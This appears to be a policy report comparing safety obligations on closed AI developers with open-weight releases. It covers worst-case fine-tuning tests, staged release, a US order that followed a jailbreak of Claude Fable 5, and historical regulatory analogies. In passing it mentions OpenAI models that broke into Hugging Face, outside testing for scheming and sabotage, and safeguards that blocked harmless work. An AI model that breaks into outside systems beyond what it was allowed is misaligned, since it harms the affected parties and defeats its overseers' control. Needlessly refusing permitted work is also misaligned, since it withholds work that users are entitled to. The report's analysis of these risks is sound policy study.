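Before publishing a model, a developer can test a copy that it has retrained to be as dangerous as possible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats this kind of analysis as necessary for any worst-case assessment of an open-weight model.

OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b are still the best-documented example. The company assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and millions of dollars to spend on computing. It compared a retrained version of the model with o3, a closed model that was below the level OpenAI calls High. In biology, a model rated High gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

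Wallace and colleagues report that the retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four internal biology tests and did worse on the other three. On outside tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, the two scored about the same. The retrained model was weaker than o3 in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model hadn't reached High capability in either field. OpenAI then published the gpt-oss weights.

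OpenAI judged gpt-oss by the same risk levels it uses for its closed models, which is a clear case of a closed developer's safety work carrying over to an open release. But OpenAI did this voluntarily, months before SB 53 took effect.

Worst-case tests show only what the testers could achieve with the methods of the time, but attackers can apply later, better methods to published weights. OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 without retraining those models, so it underestimated how dangerous they already were. This probably led it to overstate gpt-oss's marginal risk, the risk added by its release.

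Few developers have followed OpenAI's example. Casper and colleagues could name no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests before release. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), Thinking Machines, an American company led by Mira Murati, describes another case, its own models Inkling and Inkling-Small. The company ran a worst-case retraining study and gave four outside organisations early access to Inkling. Two of them were FAR.AI, which looked for dangerous abilities in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, and Apollo Research, which looked for scheming and sabotage.

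Thinking Machines concluded that publishing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond what existing open-weight models pose. Like DeepSeek's tiers, this standard depends on what competitors have released. The company also says it considered whether Inkling made harmful abilities easier to use, which a comparison of test scores could miss.

### Publishing in stages

In a staged release, a developer first offers a model on its own servers, where access safeguards work, and publishes the weights later. In the meantime, it can watch how people use the model and let outsiders test it. If they find a serious problem, the developer can still change the model or keep the weights private.

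Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported on 15 July that Thinking Machines was previewing Inkling-Small and would release the weights after testing. The company's *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026) announced the release 15 days later. Thinking Machines planned a shorter interval for its next model. According to its *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026), the company put the model online on 5 November with closed weights and intended to publish them the following week, once outside safety tests were complete.

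Government testers used a similar interval with Kimi K3. Moonshot put the model online on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI reported that the safeguards didn't stop offensive cyber work, giving defenders four days' notice before that deadline. Moonshot still published the weights. With GLM-5.2, CAISI finished its assessment 22 days after the weights came out, too late to affect the release.

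Staged release gives developers time and information, but access safeguards stop protecting the model once the weights are public. An attacker who fears detection on the developer's service can wait until then. Casper and colleagues discuss ways to keep some control for longer, such as running part of a model on the user's machine and the rest on the developer's server. Splitting the model makes it slower, and researchers don't yet know how easily attackers could reconstruct the missing part. It also prevents users from running the whole model on their own, so it only postpones the decision to publish.

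### Tests that anyone can reuse

A test written for closed models usually works on open ones with little change. CAISI measured both GLM-5.2 and its American competitors with ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University, and Z.ai later reported an ExploitBench score for GLM-5.3. Shared tests let an open-weight developer check for a danger without having to design its own test, but they don't prevent misuse.

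Public tests can be misleading, though. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on a widely used set of multiple-choice questions about biological threats, compared with 25% for random guessing. They had to drop the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. Tests of resistance to tampering are less mature. Casper and colleagues mention two recent toolkits but say that no toolkit yet covers the full range of changes an attacker could make.

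### How much transfers from closed developers

SB 53 leaves the choice of safeguards to developers, but the EU's Code of Practice gives examples, including filtering training data, filtering inputs and outputs, training models to refuse, and giving access in stages. It also calls for safeguards that are robust against fine-tuning. Özcan and colleagues explain that the Code encourages developers of open-weight models to concentrate on pre-release safeguards, clear documentation, and warnings to people who build on the model, because monitoring these models after release is difficult.

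Little of what closed developers build to stop misuse transfers to open-weight models, because they rely heavily on safeguards that depend on controlling access to the model. When CAISI measured the capabilities of the American models, it used versions without the server-side protections, because those protections cause so many refusals. Open-weight developers can reuse mostly knowledge, such as tests, risk thresholds and experience with filtering data.

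Regulated companies have also published less of this knowledge than the defenders suggest. The Deep Ignorance experiments came from the nonprofit EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, and DETER came from EPFL, a Swiss university. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several frontier developers had mentioned filtering their training data, but none had said precisely what they removed, how they removed it or how they checked that the filtering worked. Publishing those details would help open-weight developers, but SB 53 doesn't require it.

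In the table, "encouraged" refers to the EU Code. California enforces a safeguard only if a large developer has promised it in its own framework.

| Safeguard | Required or encouraged of closed developers? | Does it survive publication? | Use by open-weight developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output filters | encouraged | no, though others can add their own | Mistral AI offers one as a separate download |
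| Account checks and monitoring | encouraged | no | only on their own hosted services |
| Withdrawal | the EU can order it | no, copies remain in use | only for official copies and hosted services |
| Refusal training | encouraged | until someone retrains the model | OpenAI, Z.ai |
| Resistance to agent hijacking | not specifically | yes, because users want to keep it | GLM-5.2 resisted the public attacks that CAISI tried |
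| Filtering of training data | encouraged | yes, but reversing it was cheap in tests | OpenAI, for gpt-oss |
| Training against tampering | encouraged | only against limited retraining | no known use in a leading model |
| Worst-case testing | the EU requires evaluations; the Code encourages fine-tuning as part of them | yes, until attackers have better methods | OpenAI, Thinking Machines |
| Staged release | encouraged | no, but the findings remain useful | Thinking Machines, Moonshot, Z.ai |
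| Shared test suites | the EU requires testing, but not sharing the tests | yes | Z.ai, with ExploitBench |

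## Do the obligations drive users to open models, and do open models weaken the obligations?

Obligations on closed developers could make matters worse through displacement and erosion. In displacement, customers may move to open-weight models with fewer safeguards if rules make closed models slower to arrive, more expensive or less dependable. In erosion, closed developers gain an argument for relaxing their own safeguards once anyone can download a dangerous capability without any.

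### The order against Claude Fable 5

The US government created an extreme test of displacement in June 2026. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, and selected customers could also use Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. On 12 June, Anthropic received an order to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order covered even the company's own foreign employees, and that the company complied by switching both models off for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an official confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the order.

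*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls this the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model. Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available.

Anthropic believed the government was reacting to a jailbreak. It had seen a demonstration in which Fable 5 found a few minor, known flaws, and it replied that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. The US government and the UK's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch.

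The legal basis was shaky. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the Commerce Department used a power to tell a single company, in confidence, that it needs a licence for a certain kind of export. Its letter cited a rule about military intelligence users in a few countries, including China and Russia, but applied to foreigners from every country. It also cited a law on interim controls for emerging technology. The hardest question is whether answering a prompt exports anything, since the user receives text, not the weights. The essay calls the legal backing "novel and uncertain", while Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers it plausible.

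A lawsuit followed on 23 June. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic changed its safeguards, according to The Economist. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that access would begin to return the next day. Customers were therefore without the models for at least 18 days. No American export order could have stopped Z.ai from publishing weights in China, so the restriction applied only to the better guarded product.

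### Where the customers went

Z.ai quickly took advantage of the American order. On 13 June its founder, Jie Tang, announced GLM-5.2 with a post regretting that "access to frontier models is abruptly cut off for non-technical reasons". The company opened the model to subscribers at 5:21, apparently a reference to the time of the order. The Context's *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* calls the selling point "supply certainty", because nobody can remotely switch off a copy that a customer runs on its own machines. But the weights weren't available yet, so the first customers got a hosted service that Z.ai could also withdraw.

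The best usage data come from OpenRouter, a service that lets customers reach many companies' models through one connection. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post, gives weekly shares of the text that customers sent to the models:

| Week in June 2026 | Total (trillion tokens) | Anthropic | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 | 24 | 19.1% | – | 28.9% | 10.5% |
| 9–15 | 29 | 20.7% | – | 24.5% | 8.7% |
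| 16–22 | 32 | 17.7% | 4.7% | 25.3% | 7.7% |
| 23–29 | 32 | 17.6% | 6.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% |

The post concludes that GLM took most of what Anthropic lost, but its numbers support only a weaker claim. Anthropic's weekly traffic fell by about 0.3 trillion tokens between the second week and the fourth, while traffic to Z.ai's models grew by about 1.9 trillion. Even if every token Anthropic lost went to Z.ai, that would explain only about a sixth of the growth. Anthropic also handled more traffic in the last week of June than in the first week, before Fable 5 existed. Over the whole month, DeepSeek lost far more of its share than Anthropic did, and a customer who moves from DeepSeek to GLM-5.2 was already using an open-weight model.

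Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.1, handled about 63 billion tokens a day before the order, and 42, 36 and 50 billion on the Saturday, Sunday and Monday after it. Traffic jumped only on 16 June, when Z.ai released GLM-5.2, a better model. So customers didn't rush to the open model that was already available, perhaps because they could go back to Opus 4.8. Many of those who came for GLM-5.2 would probably have tried it even without the order.

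Chinese models had been gaining share for months by then. Quartz (2026), using figures from CNBC, reports that they had taken more than 30% of US companies' traffic on OpenRouter every week since 8 February, four months before the order, up from an average of 11% over the previous year. The usual reason was price, as Chinese open models were 60% to 90% cheaper than the top American ones, according to OpenRouter. The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter* gives the example of Lindy, a startup that moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and says it saves millions. The share kept climbing after the controls ended, reaching 60% according to eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter*.

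OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily, so its data probably overstate how fast a bank with a long contract would move. The data also can't show a slow loss of trust, which may be the greater harm. The Economist advised other countries to make sure their businesses could easily switch to non-American models running in non-American data centres. Fortune (2026) cites experts who think American policies such as the Fable controls sometimes give China an advantage.

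How much switching to open models harms safety depends on which users switch. A programmer who leaves Claude for GLM-5.2 is no more likely to attack a power grid, but Anthropic can no longer see what their agents do. Anthropic had started keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it could find and stop jailbreaks, and admitted that this hurt it somewhat with customers. It can't protect customers who have left, and it loses their revenue, some of which pays for safety work.

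### What disclosure costs

Most of SB 53 is very different from the June order. The state can't take a model off the market, and customers have no new duties. Under the June order's export controls, companies needed to trace every internal tool that might call Fable 5 and work out which of their staff were foreign nationals, as Greenberg Traurig advised. The EU can restrict or withdraw a model, and if it did this to a popular closed model, the effects could resemble those of the June order.

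There appears to be no reliable public estimate of what a frontier developer spends to comply with SB 53, New York's RAISE Act or the EU Code, but the likely scale is easy to estimate. If the framework, reports and incident procedures occupied 20 full-time people who cost $500,000 a year each, the total would be $10 million a year. That is 2% of revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large frontier developer, and 0.1% for one with revenue of $10 billion. The EU's required evaluations would add to this, but the leading companies already ran many such tests voluntarily.

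Costs like these are small next to the price gap. If Chinese models are 60% to 90% cheaper, the American ones cost between 2.5 and 10 times as much. Passing a 2% cost on to customers would turn 2.5 into 2.55. A few customers might leave at that point, but most who cared mainly about price had a much better reason to leave already. (The gap per finished task can be smaller, because some models use more tokens. *Quantitative Analysis* gives about 42,000 for GLM-5.2 and 16,000 for GPT-5.5.)

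Safeguards cost far more than reports about them. After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI expanded the monitoring of its internal systems. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects the monitoring to need about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors, and that the company paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run. No law required either step. If California adopted OpenAI's proposal to make monitoring compulsory during training, compliance would cost much more, and the worry that obligations drive users to open models would deserve more weight.

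Safeguards also inconvenience customers when they block harmless work. Anthropic acknowledged that many users found Fable's protections too broad. According to *Quantitative Analysis*, the version that returned in July automatically passed coding and debugging tasks to the weaker Opus 4.8, and users also complained about that.

### The price of a week's delay

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, makes the strongest economic case against slowing releases. He argues that developers earn back much of a model's enormous training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink (quoted in Willison, 2026). Every week of delay shortens that period.

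A week of regulatory delay takes a larger share of a developer's earnings when the open-weight lag is shorter. If the lag is five months, or about 22 weeks, and earnings are spread evenly over it, one week is worth roughly 5% of the total and the 18 days of the Fable restriction about 12%. If it is only 64 days, the release-day lag Raschka found for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a week is worth about 11% and 18 days about 28%.

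The calculation assumes that competitors arrive on a fixed date. An open-weight developer that relies on distillation can't start copying a model until it can query that model, so a late release may delay the copy too. Rival closed models can also end the profitable period before any open model does.

Ball was writing about government limits on access, and his argument doesn't fully apply to disclosure. SB 53 has no waiting period. A developer can write its transparency report while the final tests are running, so the law delays a release by a week only if the company isn't ready. A rule that made developers wait for official approval would delay even those that were ready.

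### Clauses that let safeguards fall

Erosion of the obligations starts with the reasonable idea that a developer can consider marginal risk when deciding how much protection a release needs. Several developers have written quite different versions of this idea into their safety frameworks.

| Document | What it allows | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) | Lower safeguards in an area where another developer has released a system with High or Critical capability and no comparable protection | OpenAI must confirm this rigorously, judge that overall risk doesn't meaningfully rise, announce the change, and stay more protective than the other developer |
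| Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) | Count the abilities and safeguards of other public models when judging the risk that remains; accept weight security that matches similar models' | Remaining risk must be acceptable in Google DeepMind's own judgement |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 2.2 (2025) | Lower required safeguards if another developer passes a danger threshold without equivalent ones | Anthropic must acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
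| Meta's Frontier AI Framework (2025) | Set risk levels by what a model uniquely makes possible | None comparable, because the comparison is part of the threshold itself |
| EU Code of Practice | Skip the Code's weight-security measures for a model | The model must be less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download |

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's clause when the company published it. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was preparing a new framework, but its *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, still used the existing one.

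OpenAI's conditions are the strictest on paper, but the requirement to stay "more protective" than a rival does little when the rival has published its weights. An attacker can strip most safeguards from an open model, so a closed developer can meet that requirement with a very weak filter. That leaves the condition that overall risk mustn't meaningfully rise as nearly the only effective constraint. OpenAI can also take rivals' deployments into account without announcing it. Its safety advisers consider the baseline risk from those deployments when they decide whether safeguards are sufficient, and the framework's duty to announce a change doesn't apply to that judgement.

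Google DeepMind reasons, for example, that if other models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026) objects that the framework as a whole relies on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

The EU exception seems reasonable because a thief gains little from stealing a model when a better one is free, but it depends on how developers decide which model is better. If they went only by the general index that Raschka used, Kimi K3.1 Pro would exempt every closed model on public sale before September 2026. Some of those models may be much better than it at hacking, as government testers found when they compared closed models with the earlier Kimi K3. A developer that used an overall score could therefore stop protecting the weights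 a criminal would most want.

### Three releases

A hypothetical example shows how the standard can fall one step at a time. Each AI system gets a score for how much dangerous help it could provide, which is multiplied by the share of dangerous requests that get past its safeguards. A misuser picks the system with the highest result. The best existing open-weight model scores 10 and effectively blocks nothing, so misusers can get 10 units of help. Each developer then allows itself to exceed the current maximum by up to 20%, because it considers that increase insignificant.

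| Release | Help without safeguards | Share blocked | Help a misuser gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing open-weight model | 10 | 0% | 10 |
| 1. Closed model | 40 | 70% | 12 |
| 2. New open-weight model | 14.4 | 0% | 14.4 |
| 3. Stronger closed model | 60 | 71% | 17.3 |

The developer of the first closed model had planned to block 95% of requests, which would have left misusers with 2 units of help from that model. Because 10 units were already available elsewhere, it blocked only 70%, which raised the maximum to 12. The open-weight developer then measured its model against 12, and the last developer measured against 14.4. Each release added no more than 20%, but together they increased the help available to misusers by 73%.

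The numbers are invented, but the mechanism requires only an allowance for small increases and a starting point that moves after every release. DeepSeek's tiers have a moving starting point, since they compare each new model with the best ones already available. If every developer instead kept to a fixed limit of 12, nobody could publish an unguarded model above that level, and the last developer would have to block 80% of requests.

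Measurement errors can do the same damage as a deliberate allowance. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro appeared about six months closer to the closed frontier than it did in CAISI's tests. A closed developer that trusted such benchmarks might conclude that a capability was public long before it was.

### What holds the standard up

Fixed thresholds are the most direct way to keep open models from weakening the obligations. OpenAI's High threshold in biology is based on how much a model helps novices compared with the tools available in 2021, and that baseline is fixed. The capability still counts as High even if many open models later match it, and OpenAI has to justify any weaker safeguard separately. If the baseline were today's tools, the same model could drop out of the category once competitors caught up.

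Disclosure makes it harder to lower a standard quietly. OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with SB 53, and the framework's rules for accepting risk contain no allowance for rivals' models. If OpenAI added one, SB 53 would require it to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. But a company whose published framework already contains a flexible clause can apply it without amending the framework. Outsiders would then have to spot the change in the summary of risk assessments in the company's next transparency report.

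Government tests address the measurement problem, because CAISI and AISI don't sell models and a closed developer could use their results to check whether a particular capability is public. But none of the clauses in the table makes such a test a condition.

The slide is possible but has not yet been shown to have happened. No developer is publicly known to have invoked a clause like OpenAI's. When OpenAI classed its Astra model as Critical for cybersecurity on 1 September, it called for stronger safeguards, even though Z.ai had published GLM-5.3's weights four days earlier.

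### The case for the clauses

When a closed developer refuses to give help that people can get elsewhere, it protects nobody from a determined attacker. The refusal inconveniences people with good reasons to ask, such as a security team that needs to prove a flaw is serious, and gives them a reason to use an open model with no monitoring. Google DeepMind argues that some safeguards lose much of their value to society unless every developer of similarly capable models adopts them.

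Anthropic's complaint about the June order was an argument about marginal risk. If GPT-5.5 and other public models could find the same minor flaws, withdrawing Fable 5 reduced the danger little and took a carefully guarded model off a market full of less guarded ones. If the government had asked how much risk the jailbreak added, it might have left the model on sale while Anthropic fixed the problem.

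The argument covers only capabilities that are already public. Fable 5 could do far more than find a few known flaws, so other models' ability to find those flaws was no reason to drop its protections against misuse for larger tasks. The argument also assumes that misusers will switch models, but the least skilled or patient may not.

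## What happened when earlier laws bound only the leading producers?

Rules for other technologies have also fallen mainly on the leaders while others caught up. The United States limited exports of encryption and powerful computers when American companies led the world in both. It requires the first maker of a drug to prove that the drug is safe and effective, and it lets California set stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the country. Leading makers of synthetic DNA check their orders for dangerous sequences, but many smaller ones don't. The last two cases match AI only loosely, because California's limits apply to every company that sells new cars there, and the DNA companies started their checks voluntarily.

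### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. An eavesdropper can try every possible key, but each extra bit of key length doubles the number of keys to try. For decades the United States classed encryption products as munitions, so companies needed individual licences to export them. According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), one of the two main purposes of these export controls was to delay the spread of strong encryption around the world.

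In 1992 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, agreed to faster approval for products with keys of up to 40 bits. Diffie and Landau estimate in *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy* that a personal computer of the time could break such a key in about a month. The government's own Data Encryption Standard (DES) used 56-bit keys, which would have taken the same computer about 65,000 (2^16) times as long to break, or over 5,000 years.

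Foreign cryptographers weren't behind at all. A Swiss cipher called IDEA, published in 1990 and 1991, already used 128-bit keys. Turning such ciphers into products that people bought took longer. A government study in 1996 found that American software still dominated world markets. Three years later, Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, counted 805 foreign products from 35 countries, 149 more than in December 1997. At least 167 used ciphers stronger than DES, and the average quality was similar to that of American products. (Americans for Computer Privacy, a group that campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the survey.)

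The controls also drove customers away, as critics fear AI rules will. The German company Brokat offered banks stronger encryption than Netscape and Microsoft provided in the browsers they exported. It took half the European market for internet banking software, then moved into other kinds of electronic commerce.

The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* describes how the government loosened its rules in steps. From late 1996, companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to add, within two years, a way for the authorities to recover the keys. In 1998 the government dropped that condition. In January 2000 it allowed companies to export products with any key length, once officials had reviewed them, to most buyers outside seven countries it accused of supporting terrorism.

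Diffie and Landau give several reasons for the retreat. Internet commerce needed strong encryption, and the American military wanted to buy ordinary commercial software that included it. Open-source software also weakened the controls, which were designed for programs with an identifiable manufacturer. Programmers scattered around the world were now writing software together, and foreigners could easily add encryption to an American program exported without it. A regulator who wants to control what people do with published weights has much the same problem.

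Yet Diffie and Landau judge that the export controls succeeded for forty of their fifty years. The controls even weakened encryption inside the United States, where no law restricted it. American computer companies typically made more than half their sales abroad and didn't want to build two versions of each product, so they often sold the weak one at home too. This was a success for the NSA but left many people with poor security. Some of the damage outlasted the controls. In 2015 researchers showed that many websites still accepted the weak export keys and that attackers could trick browsers into using them, a flaw known as FREAK.

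The technical reviews also continued after the limits on key length had gone, and exporters had to report many sales of the stronger products. Officials learned about American products this way, but not about the foreign ones that had made the old limits so hard to defend. Foreign companies did adopt DES, an American standard, although no American law required them to. Many of the foreign products in the 1999 survey used it, and at least 123 used a stronger version, Triple DES.

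### Powerful computers

The United States also restricted exports of computers that could help design weapons, based on their speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Under a rule of January 1996, exporters needed a licence to sell computers above 7,000 MTOPS to civilian buyers in countries such as Russia and China, according to GAO, the office that audits the government for Congress. Exporters also had to keep records and report on sales of computers starting at 2,000 MTOPS.

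Exporters had to work out for themselves whether a buyer was civilian. According to GAO's *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers*, in 1997 exporters shipped several computers without a licence to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and a military user in China. Congress then made companies notify the government before such sales. Officials could also inspect a computer after delivery to confirm where it was, but they couldn't tell from the inspection how its owner used it.

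The government kept raising the limit, to 28,000 MTOPS in August 2000, 85,000 in January 2001 and 190,000 in January 2002. The 2002 limit was 27 times the 1996 limit, equivalent to doubling about every 15 months. The last two increases together multiplied the limit by almost seven in 17 months, much faster than processors were improving.

GAO's *Export Controls* found that when officials argued that machines at the old levels had become too common to control, they relied on manufacturers' predictions about their next mass-produced processors instead of actual sales. Foreign competition was also weaker than their argument implied. In an earlier review, GAO had found that American companies' overseas subsidiaries, which had to obey the American rules, dominated the market abroad. Japan, Germany and Britain had similar controls. Two of three Japanese competitors told GAO that they sold nothing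 to countries such as Russia and China.

The government justified the 2002 increase in the control threshold by predicting that systems with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would reach the market in large numbers early that year. GAO concluded that the increase was "not adequately justified", according to IT World Canada's *GAO*. Itanium went on to sell far less than its makers had forecast. A better argument for the increase was that buyers could already link many small, uncontrolled computers into clusters with the power of a large one. By 2006 the government had switched to a different unit of measurement, but GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) still found that the government's reasoning didn't fully meet Congress's requirements.

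A fixed limit on computers covered more and more ordinary machines over time, so officials had to either raise it or keep licensing those machines. A fixed training-compute threshold for AI also covers more models as developers use more compute, but it misses models that are trained efficiently. Raising the threshold would fix the first problem and make the second worse.

### New drugs and generic copies

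Since 1962, the maker of a new drug has had to prove to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug works, not only that it is safe, which takes long and expensive trials on people. For the next two decades, a company that wanted to sell a copy generally needed its own evidence of safety and efficacy. It could sometimes cite published studies instead, but USP's *Timeline* records only 19 approvals by that route between 1979 and 1983.

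Since the Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984, the maker of a generic drug has been able to rely on the FDA's earlier finding that the original is safe and effective. The maker must show that its copy is bioequivalent, meaning that it acts in the same way as the original at the same dose. The FDA received about 1,050 applications for new generics in 1985. Generics made up 19% of American prescriptions in 1984, more than 53% in 2004 and over 90% today, according to the FDA's *40th anniversary generic drug approval pathway*.

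In return, the original maker gets a period of exclusivity, typically five years or more, before the FDA approves copies (Pew Charitable Trusts, *FDA Approves More Generic Drugs but Competition Still Lags*, 2019). The law therefore sets much of the lag between leader and follower, and the leader can use that time to earn back the cost of its trials. The Congressional Research Service's *The Hatch-Waxman Act* points out that generic drugs would not exist without the research and testing that the original makers paid for.

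The Hatch-Waxman Act has worked very well by its own aims. *Hatch-Waxman Turns 30* (2015) reported that generics made up 84% of prescriptions but less than 20% of drug spending. It also found that companies had deliberately manipulated the system. In one practice, the original maker pays a generic company to stay off the market for a time. The Congressional Research Service's *The Hatch-Waxman Act* (2016) reports that some observers blame the law's structure for these deals and others consider them harmful to competition.

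The two decades before 1984 may be the most useful part of this history for AI. The leading drug makers were already producing safety data, but few generic makers could use it. The trials became valuable to generic makers and their customers when Congress gave those makers a right to rely on the results.

### California's car standards

When Congress took control of exhaust standards for new cars in 1967, it first planned to stop every state from setting its own. California's representatives won an exception because of the state's severe smog and its early work on the problem, according to the National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006). California can set its own standards if they protect people at least as well overall as the federal ones, but it needs a federal waiver to enforce them. Other states can then adopt California's standards.

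California's low-emission vehicle programme of 1990 became a model for the federal standards. As of 2025, 17 other states and the District of Columbia had adopted at least some of California's rules. California estimates that it and these states accounted for more than 40% of the new cars and other light vehicles registered in the United States in 2023.

In 2006 a National Research Council committee found that California's standards also tended to lead to better emission controls, which benefited the rest of the country too, according to Environmental Protection's *Government Study Finds California's Emissions Standards Scientifically Sound* (2006). The committee thought the standards were still necessary after almost forty years because parts of the state remained polluted.

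In California, at least, no car maker could catch up while staying outside these rules, because even a Japanese or German company had to meet them from the first car it sold there. The standards were more vulnerable to politics. In June 2025 Congress revoked the waivers for three California rules, including one that would have phased out most new petrol cars.

### Screening DNA orders

Many laboratories order DNA from companies that build it to the customer's sequence. In 2002 scientists announced that they had made poliovirus from such DNA, without starting from a live virus. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces how the industry reacted. A few companies already compared orders with lists of dangerous organisms. In 2006 a British newspaper ordered a short piece of smallpox DNA to a house in London, and that summer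 seven companies formed a group to agree on common precautions. They wanted to prevent misuse and to influence any future regulation.

The gene synthesis industry nearly settled for a weaker standard. In 2009 two of the largest manufacturers proposed checking orders automatically, which was cheaper because no expert reviewed the results. Critics said this was less effective than what many companies already did, and the manufacturers soon dropped the proposal. That November, the two manufacturers and three other companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose members agreed to check every order and have a person review the suspicious ones. The US government published similar draft guidance eight days later. Some people in the industry thought the final version, published in 2010, recommended less than companies were already doing.

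The voluntary checks left large gaps. *Competitive Compliance* (2026), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, cites an estimate that companies still fill 20% of orders without screening them. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, infers the same figure from the market share of International Gene Synthesis Consortium members, about 80%. Outside the consortium, screening is rare. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 69 of more than 700 known providers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify. A company that doesn't screen can charge less and deliver faster. This advantage grows as DNA gets cheaper, because the cost of having experts review suspicious orders doesn't fall with it.

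The 20% estimate assumes that the members' checks work, but they may not work well. Zakaria and colleagues describe a test in which a fictitious organisation with no laboratory ordered genetic material from a dangerous virus. Of 38 providers, 36 shipped it. IGSC members did hardly better than non-members, with 12 of 13 shipping it compared with 24 of 25. The orders were designed to get past screening, so members may do much better against a careless buyer.

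Benchtop machines, which let a laboratory make its own DNA, are another gap. A White House policy of 5 November 2026 addresses part of this gap. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that scientists with federal funding for life science will have to buy DNA and machines from certified suppliers. The suppliers must screen all orders of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code), and new machines must refuse any job that an approved screening system hasn't cleared. Scientists who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, 18 years after the leading companies agreed on their protocol.

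The US policy on synthetic DNA doesn't apply to buyers without federal money, who do an estimated 25% of American research on human pathogens. It also doesn't apply to the many benchtop machines that laboratories already own. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University warned about those machines. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange old machines but doesn't require it.

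Screening may spread further than the law requires, because foreign companies that want American customers have a reason to screen. The United States buys 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA, according to Mehta and Hopkins (2026) in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*. Two large Chinese providers, BGI and Tsingke Biotech, have already joined the IGSC. Mehta and Hopkins think rules for the whole American market could reduce the risk from roughly half of all orders worldwide.

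The leaders now want the law to bind their competitors. In June 2026, American DNA manufacturers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking for mandatory screening (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026)). The manufacturers would gain commercially, because they already pay for screening and some of their rivals don't.

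### The cases compared

| Case | What the leaders did | How fast others caught up | Did it meet its aim? | What lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption exports, until 2000 | Needed special approval to sell strong products abroad | Foreign ciphers by 1991, hundreds of products by 1999 | Yes, for about 40 of 50 years | Product reviews, and DES as a standard |
| Computer exports, 1996–2002 | Needed a licence above a performance limit | Few foreign rivals, but ordinary machines kept approaching the limit | Partly; some machines reached weapons laboratories | Limits based on computing power, at higher levels |
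| Drug approval, with generics since 1984 | Prove that a drug is safe and effective | Typically five years or more, largely set by law | Yes | Trial findings that generic makers rely on |
| California car standards, since 1967 | Meet stricter exhaust limits | At once, for makers that sold there | Partly; cleaner cars, but some areas still polluted | Cleaner technology, and standards that other states adopted |
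| DNA screening, since 2009 | Voluntarily check orders and customers | About 80% of the market takes part, but few small providers | Partly; most members failed a hard test | A shared protocol, and the basis for later rules |

The table seems to support the distinction between duties that work only while the leading producers are ahead and duties that last, although several facts don't fit it. The United States gave up most of its limits on encryption and kept loosening those on computers. The drug trials, the car standards and the DNA protocol all remained useful to companies that came later.

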